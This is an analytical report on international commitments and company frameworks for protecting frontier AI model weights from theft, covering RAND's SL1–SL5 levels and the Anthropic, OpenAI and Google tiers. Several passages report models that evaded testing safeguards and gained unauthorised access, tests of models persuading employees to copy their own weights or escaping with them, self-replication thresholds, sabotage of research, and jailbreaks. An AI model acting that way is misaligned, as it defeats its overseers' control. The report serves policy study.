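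The G7 code named algorithms, which went some way towards protecting the algorithmic secrets that the White House commitment had left out. But the code is voluntary guidance that no company had to sign.

Britain and South Korea then hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two texts compare as follows:

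| | G7 code | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to protect | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Proprietary and unreleased weights |
| How much protection | Whatever suits the circumstances and the risks | Enough to keep risks within thresholds the company sets |
| If protection falls short | No stated consequence | In the extreme, the company won't develop or deploy the model |
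| What to publish | Risk management policies, with no deadline | A safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 |

The companies at Seoul promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This repeats the heading of the White House commitment word for word but omits the sentences under it, such as the one limiting access to people whose jobs require it. Taken alone, this part of the Seoul text is weaker than the original.

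The main addition was a link between security and risk thresholds, much as the British paper had suggested. Each company would set the thresholds at which it considered severe risks intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep its models below them. One of the listed methods was "robust security controls for unreleased model weights."

Suppose a company decides that a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons is acceptable only if a criminal gang couldn't steal it. Under the Seoul commitments, if tests show that a new model has this ability and the company's security can't stop such a gang, the company has to improve its security or stop work on the model. The White House commitment included no such requirement. At Seoul, companies also agreed in principle with the point DasSarma made in 2022, that the difficulty of securing a dangerous model is a reason not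 to train it.

A company could still avoid the difficult choice by setting its thresholds very high. The Seoul text doesn't specify which attackers a company's security must be able to stop. It also lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information, though they should share more with trusted bodies such as their own governments. These exceptions are reasonable for details of weight security, but they make it hard for outsiders to check whether companies are keeping the commitments.

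### Who signed and who published

All seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 signed at Seoul, as did Cohere and IBM, which had joined those commitments that September. The other seven were Mistral; Musk's xAI; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; and Zhipu from China. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* called the agreement a "historic first". Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined by February 2025.

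At least ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before they signed at Seoul, so the deadline can't have been their reason. Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published in February 2025, close to the summit, which is good evidence that the deadline affected at least when they published. xAI published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but did not finish until August. Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu missed the deadline.

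METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already looked for common features in the policies available in August 2024. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that every policy committed the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. The strength of these protections varies widely between companies.

The Paris summit did little with the frameworks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that it ignored the promises made at Seoul and became a showcase for French technology companies. The United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. Companies had submitted their frameworks by the deadline governments set, but there was no agreed way for governments to judge them.

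### The attackers in the European code

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security commitment, a company must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop, which the White House and Seoul texts didn't require. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and may soon be able to do. The code doesn't explicitly mention state-backed attackers, but a company with one of the world's best models would find it hard to argue that it expected none. The duty to protect a model's weights ends if the company publishes or securely deletes them.

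### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign, nor did the United States or China.

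The Paris Call's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and better reporting of serious incidents. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers also agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut the models down. None of these commitments is specifically about protecting weights. The Call appears to address weights only indirectly, by citing the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork.

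The declaration might still help with theft. Global News reports in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the signatories want "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The theft of a frontier model's weights would surely be a serious cyber incident. If companies interpret the phrase that way, they will have promised to report thefts, a promise they did not make in July 2023. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements don't work unless regulators follow up on them.

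Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is much less developed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public. The outline doesn't mention weights, but the last aim includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could justify a commitment on weight theft.

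### Why attention moved

Testing was already on the agenda at Bletchley, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that only the companies developing new models were testing them for safety. He announced an agreement to test models with governments before release. His *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presents the agreement as one of the summit's main achievements.

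By 2026, the models' behaviour had changed. In September, more than 20 leaders backed a statement that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and were "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). They asked for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators and shared reports of serious incidents (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Securing a model's weights against theft doesn't stop the model from breaking into other people's computers while its developer is running it.

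Burnham worried most that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Although Trump rejects international oversight, the American accord of September 2026 also concentrated on audits and internal controls, as Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

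Governments still worry about theft. On 16 November 2026, a week after the Paris Call, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect the sensitive technologies and infrastructure behind AI, including software and knowledge, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Governments may be starting to address theft in agreements about protecting technology instead of agreements about safety, because the United States is more willing to sign them.

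The shift doesn't show that weights are now safe. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and attackers could use the same tools against AI companies. The AI Security Institute is working on standards to make sure companies develop the most capable systems "securely", a task it described in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It plans to publish details for international discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, but it doesn't intend to impose requirements on developers. The standards could give weight security a place in the Manchester Compact.

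## The RAND study that gave the debate a common scale

On 30 May, eight days after the Seoul summit ended, RAND (2024) published the final version of *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. The companies at Seoul had promised "robust" controls without specifying whom those controls should stop. RAND's levels at least let people inside and outside a company discuss that question in the same terms.

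Some developers already had policies that required stronger protection for more dangerous models. These policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but RAND found that they did not yet contain concrete security plans, and it offered its levels as a "rough blueprint". It also argued that companies shouldn't settle such questions entirely on their own, because one security team's odd view of the threat could affect people far outside the company.

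### The interviews and the money

In late 2023, RAND had published an interim report by Nevo, Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. It described about 40 ways to steal weights. Nevo told VentureBeat that he wasn't worried about the models of the time, but that companies were "not on track" to protect weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said in the same article that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that held Claude's weights.

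Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley joined the team for the final report, and Matheny was not an author. The team studied academic papers, government guidance and accounts of past breaches, but relied most on interviews with 32 experts. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two studied insider threats. The other 18 were current or former employees of frontier AI companies. They knew the companies' defences well, but 14 still worked for organisations that the recommendations would affect.

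The experts RAND thanks by name include Anne Neuberger, whose White House team had briefed companies on security in 2023, and Clinton. The people it thanks for help with editing, reviewing and strategy include Karnofsky and Heim, who had both been calling for better security at AI companies since 2022.

RAND says only that "gifts from RAND supporters" funded the study. One large supporter was Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had struggled to hire its own security expert. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page on the website of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships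 and Research (2024)* lists a further $2.5 million in April 2024, recommended by Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on security careers.

Matheny could decide how to spend all three gifts. He put the first and last into a policy training programme and a research fund for emerging technology and security. That fund may have helped pay for the study, but RAND doesn't identify the donors.

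In 2023, Anthropic named Matheny to the five-member trust that oversees the company. RAND staff also helped draft Biden's executive order, especially the part that made companies report how they protected their weights. A RAND spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that the staff had supplied substantial drafts. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee objected to these ties in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. Much of the letter accuses the administration of using AI rules to censor Americans, which has little to do with weights.

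The connections are real and probably help explain why RAND took up the subject. They give less reason to doubt the recommendations, because most of the measures at the lower levels are ordinary good practice in any company with secrets.

### From 38 attacks to five levels

RAND sorted 38 ways of getting at a model's weights into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or misusing passwords and other credentials
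- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
- exploiting features specific to AI
- eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks
- getting physical access to machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or extorting people

The team included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that weren't public. Many of the attacks are mundane. Hackers began their break-in at LastPass, the password manager company, by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix became available. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. At the other extreme, the list includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

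RAND defined its five classes of attacker before listing the attacks. It put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because protecting against either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap.

For each class, the experts estimated how likely a single operation was to carry out each attack, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the machine-learning software behind a model, and the most capable states more than an 80% chance.

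These figures are for an attack on an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. But each figure covers only one attempt. If ten amateurs each had a 15% chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The real chance would probably be lower, because amateurs tend to try the same things and fail for the same reasons.

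RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belonged at each level. If an attack scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the corresponding level needed a defence against it. For example, if criminals score 1 for an attack and leading intelligence services score 3, the defence first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are feasible for states but probably not for anyone weaker, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook them. RAND adjusted the lists of protections over several rounds of comments from the experts.

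| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less but start with access | Restricted ways of using the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
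| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, employees work with a model through software that lets them use the weights but makes copying them difficult. At SL4, a company no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it has to build the protection into specialised equipment.

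RAND is also more cautious about the highest level, SL5. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" most or all of the operations in question, but only that a system at SL5 could "plausibly" be claimed to do so. For both SL4 and SL5, RAND mainly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to use force against it.

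### What companies could do within a year

RAND listed eight urgent measures. It said companies should write a security plan specifically for weight theft, gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and reduce the number of people who can reach them. They should also make it harder to copy weights through the software that staff use, and set up insider threat programmes. RAND wanted several layers of defence, so that one failure wouldn't expose the weights, and outside testers who realistically imitate the likely attackers. It also recommended confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while a chip is using them.

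The report says "most" of these measures were feasible within about a year, while the press release says all of them were. The report is more reliable here, because it describes confidential computing as harder than the rest and not yet ready for routine use.

RAND also found that frontier AI companies had not yet fully implemented these measures, which included insider threat programmes and limits on access that seven companies had promised the White House ten months earlier. RAND didn't say which companies fell short, so the finding doesn't prove that any particular signatory broke its promise. But it is better evidence than a company's silence, since RAND had interviewed eight senior security staff from the industry.

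RAND was much more pessimistic about the top of the scale, concluding that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Developing and installing the necessary protections might take five years, and reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Companies could begin by setting up isolated networks for research, physically limiting how fast data could leave, and developing hardware that held the weights and returned only the model's answers.

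Companies can in principle train their models on an isolated network, but they make money by letting millions of people use those models online.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since turned SL3 into 262 specific controls, adapted from an existing US government catalogue. They cover 31 kinds of attack, and RAND thinks companies could put them in place in six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre for running finished models, with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction. Builders could use proven technology, but the software would be fixed, connections limited and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and trials. The design is a partial answer to the 2024 warning, but it wouldn't suit a chatbot updated every few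 weeks.

### How far to trust the estimates

The scores from 1 to 5 are less precise than they look. RAND describes them as a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments that the team couldn't average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. An expert who didn't comment on a score may therefore have agreed with it or may not have known enough to judge it.

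RAND tried to correct for this by showing experts the draft scores and bringing them together in workshops. It also ignored claims that known cases contradicted, such as that criminals couldn't do something they had already done. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking by weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and the abilities of states. Some thought a company couldn't secure its weights unless it limited access to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some thought cheap and very effective and others useless and disruptive.

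The scale is most reliable at SL1 and SL2, where the experts converged. At SL3 some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. The arguments about China and other states mostly concern SL4 and SL5, where the estimates are weakest.

Many of the relevant incidents are also secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND responds to sceptics that a study based only on published cases would systematically underestimate states, because the best attacks are the least likely to become public. This is a good reason to interview officials, but readers can't check what the officials said, and people who spend their careers countering spies might overestimate what spies can do. For most of the attacks, though, an appendix gives public examples.

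RAND says outsiders might also underestimate states because states can reuse what they already have. A flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or discover, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little. An analyst who considers only the initial cost might wrongly assume that the state would use the flaw only on a valuable target. The budgets in the table leave out decades of earlier investment, so they understate what the strongest attackers can bring to a single operation.

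Another objection is that security levels encourage box-ticking. RAND admits that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses, but argues that an overly flexible one can leave a company insecure even if it follows all the instructions. As a compromise, RAND published concrete lists but called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It advises security teams to use the lists to inform their decisions and to depart from them where they have good reason.

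The compromise leaves the meaning of a level ambiguous. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but it also lists the minimum measures that such a system would need. A company could complete almost the whole list and still fail to stop these attackers, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption is of little use if an engineer has left an unprotected copy of the weights on a test server. A company might also stop the same attackers with somewhat different measures. Anyone who claims that a company is "at SL3" should say whether they mean that it can probably stop these attackers or that it has taken the listed measures.

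### From guidance to a grade

Companies and journalists have begun to use RAND's security levels. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated the newspaper's description of the scale as a "widely accepted set of standards". Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, used the term "Rand SL-3" to assess both companies, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

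RAND's influence on government texts is harder to establish. The European code of July 2025 requires a company to name the attackers its security should stop, which is the central idea of RAND's scale. But Yudkowsky had graded security in a similar way in 2017, and some developers had done so in their policies before RAND's final report, so the resemblance alone doesn't show where the European Commission got the idea.

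The levels probably spread because they are short and easy to compare. "SL3 out of five" fits in a headline, and an official can use it without understanding confidential computing. This use also turns guidance for security teams into a public grade, which was not the intent. The 262 controls from 2026 should make such grades easier to verify, though they also give a company many more items to check off.

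### The same method for algorithmic secrets

The original study covered only weights. A sequel on algorithmic secrets appeared in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for it, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They kept the five classes of attacker and the nine categories of attack, and listed 44 attacks, six of them new. The new ones include reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, and exploiting former employees.

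The scoring was more mechanical than in 2024. Experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether the proposed measures would counter it. The team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' ability with the strength of the protection to find levels that were too weak or too strict. This makes the procedure easier to follow, but there were so few experts that one or two changed answers could move a score noticeably.

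Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five levels for secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the levels for weights. A company must protect its weights first, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The levels for weights and methods don't have to match. A company that thinks spies are more likely to target its weights might choose SL4 for them and ISL2 for its methods.

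Even amateurs could carry out some attacks on secrets by exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. The workshop participants worried most about people, including researchers who let something slip at a conference. The main defence is to divide up information so that few employees know a whole method. A company's own AI tools can undermine this, because a coding assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

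The two highest levels would also restrict researchers' travel and communication and require vetting to government standards. These rules would interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers have to discuss methods to improve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which methods are worth that disruption, and they take no position on whether the spread of better methods would benefit or harm society.

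## Security tiers enter developers' frameworks, 2023 to 2026

RAND's levels describe which attackers a company can stop, but not when it needs to stop them. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks that link security to what a model can do. A developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and moves to a higher security tier when a model is close to having one of those abilities.

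Under the White House commitment of July 2023, companies were to give much the same protection to every unreleased frontier model. With tiers, a company can spend less on protecting harmless models. It also has to decide how it would protect a dangerous model before it has one, when less money depends on the answer. METR introduced the idea in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked on the idea with METR, describes one goal as creating "forcing functions". A company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections has a strong reason to build those protections quickly.

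### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) was first, with a policy that took effect on 19 September. It based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, which required protection against opportunistic attackers. For this level, it repeated its White House promises about weights, although it didn't think that merely possessing Claude 2 was very dangerous.

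A model would need ASL-3 protection if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes that caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also need this protection if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it would reach the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

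Anthropic counted any ability that someone could bring out of a model for less than 1% of its training cost. This included abilities the model refused to use, because Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for that price. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, the limit would be $780,000.

At ASL-3, Anthropic wanted hackers, terrorists and industrial spies to be unlikely to steal the weights, though this goal excluded about ten non-state groups with state backing or comparable resources. It promised only to make theft a "significant expense" for states. To guard against insiders, Anthropic would require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and staff would access the weights through controlled software instead of downloading them. The company also promised to share its training techniques only with people who needed to know them,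 which would give algorithmic secrets some protection. It developed these measures with members of the RAND team, whose report was not yet finished.

Anthropic would pause training if security wasn't ready in time. It planned to test a model whenever the model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the warning would come at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units, just below that level, would be tested again by 39.6, well before it reached 60.

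This calculation works only if the company knows roughly where the danger begins. According to Anthropic's (2026) list of revisions, the company admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on rough predictions. The version of the policy published that month dropped the fixed margin and allowed six months between tests.

If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But even the first version of the policy said Anthropic might loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

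Anthropic only sketched ASL-4. Under it, theft should be too costly even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself, and outside auditors should check the protections. Anthropic expected meeting these requirements to take several years of planning and new security research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A "high" rating in any area would require stronger security. For example, a model would be rated "high" for CBRN if it meaningfully helped anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a known threat. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would assess the model without its safeguards when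 deciding whether it needed stronger security.

OpenAI was much vaguer about the security itself. Its security team would decide what was necessary, which might include restricting access to the weights to named people or running the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI promised to protect the model from "relevant actors" but didn't set a general standard for how capable those actors might be. In one example, the relevant actors for a highly persuasive model included foreign disinformation groups. This approach makes some sense, because models with different abilities attract different thieves, but it gave outsiders no way to tell whether OpenAI had done enough.

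OpenAI promised to have the stronger security in place by the time a model reached "high" risk. Under its explicit rules for stopping work, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still above "medium" after all safeguards, or continue developing one that was still above "high". No separate rule required it to stop training if the weights were poorly protected.

OpenAI also considered that a model might help steal its own weights. Its sample tests included persuading employees to copy the weights to a new location and breaking through any important layer of the defences around the weights. A model that could escape with its own weights under the company's existing security would count as a critical risk.

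Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 May 2024, about two weeks before RAND's final report. Google defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. One example was a model that could help an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack, such as one that disrupts a country's infrastructure. Google also described five levels of security and matched the upper four to RAND's scale, using the interim report:

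| Google's level in 2024 | Main protection | Rough RAND equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Standard industry controls | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models | SL3 |
| 2 | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone without a business need | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3 | Developers can reach models only from specially protected workstations | SL4 |
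| 4 | People generally can't reach the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval | SL5 |

Google's framework was more specific about security than OpenAI's, but Google hadn't yet decided which security level each dangerous ability required. If a model approached a threshold before the right protections were ready, Google would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Google aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

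On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each dangerous capability. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI adopted the practice in the frameworks they published around the Seoul deadline that month, and METR later counted twelve developers with policies of this kind.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first of the three to apply a new tier in practice when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model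 they had tested before. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and didn't approach the threshold.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold either. It applied the protections because it couldn't rule this out, and kept the option of removing them if further tests were reassuring. This was a cautious reading of the policy. Tests of dangerous abilities take longer and become harder to interpret as models approach a threshold, so a company that waits for certainty may release several dangerous models first. But Anthropic didn't have to act on the policy's harder promise, to pause even a valuable model if the protections weren't ready, because it had begun preparing them before it needed them.

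Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans to grant temporary access to weights only after an employee gave a reason and a colleague approved the request. It also planned to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder tried to access them.

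### The insider footnote

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before announcing that it had met it. Until then, the only insiders that the policy explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

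The timing of Anthropic's change is objectionable because tiers put pressure on a company only if it has to improve its security to meet them, and rewriting a footnote is much easier. Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it and judged whether it had complied. The change was also larger than the word "minor" suggests, because many of the people best placed to steal weights are skilled engineers who already work for the company, and RAND had put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs.

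Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main concern about a model like Opus 4 was that large numbers of people would get access without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. Anthropic worried mostly that models able to automate junior AI research might sabotage its work from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

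The point about jailbreaks is plausible, since anyone with an account can look for one, while only a few people can copy the weights. Having so few potential thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful. An employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model in one step, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The company can often fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall published weights.

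The amendment changed Anthropic's commitments but didn't necessarily weaken its security practices. Two-person authorisation still makes theft harder for an insider, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. A company may reasonably decline to promise protection it isn't sure it can provide. Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had made that decision a year earlier, or if it had announced that ASL-3 security was not ready for such insiders and explained why it was releasing the model anyway.

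### Making the weights slow to steal

Most of the ASL-3 controls would suit any company with valuable secrets. Anthropic singled out one that takes advantage of the weights' size by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At 1 megabyte per second, the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 23 days to transfer out.

Such a limit still leaves room for ordinary business because text is compact. If a token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabyte a second can carry 250,000 tokens a second to customers. Images, research data and backups need far more bandwidth. A large company also runs its models in many places, each with its own copy of the weights and its own traffic.

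A thief can cut the 23 days to just under six by shrinking the model to a quarter of its size. If the company limits each connection separately and the thief finds four, the smaller file can be taken out in about 35 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all the routes out combined. No one person should be able to raise it.

The delay also helps only if someone notices the theft. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months. At 1 megabyte a second, that is long enough to copy the whole model 18 times. Anthropic's approach was to watch for unusual traffic and block it automatically. In 2025 it called its limits "preliminary" and hoped to eventually lower them enough that it would very probably catch a thief before the weights were gone, even one who had already broken into much of its network. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems,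 which also helped it detect and respond to other attacks.

### Google's higher floor, and the exceptions

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, made Google's recommendations firmer in one respect by introducing "Security Level 2+". This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The framework recommends it for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The level numbers now follow RAND's scale, but Google commits only to each level's goals, not to RAND's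 lists of measures.

Google stops at 2+ for CBRN because it thinks the people such a model would help most have few resources and probably couldn't steal it from a company with good security. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same, but a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that defenders could use AI too and that stricter security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile.

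The exceptions in Google's framework matter more than the numbers. Google can accept a lower level of security if it matches what other companies use for similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that its recommendations will be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. This is partly true, because a criminal who can easily steal one company's model has little need to steal an equally capable one from Google. But if every company may match the others, all of them can stay at the same low level and call it adequate. The argument also fails for the world's most capable model, since a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

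An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher minimum but criticised the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI replaced its beta framework on 15 April 2025, going by the date on Longterm Wiki's copy of the announcement. It has since also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate section on managing security risks.

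### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise was unconditional apart from the emergency clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By the version of July 2026, the parts that bear on theft were as follows:

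| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
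| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and log all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for threats | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

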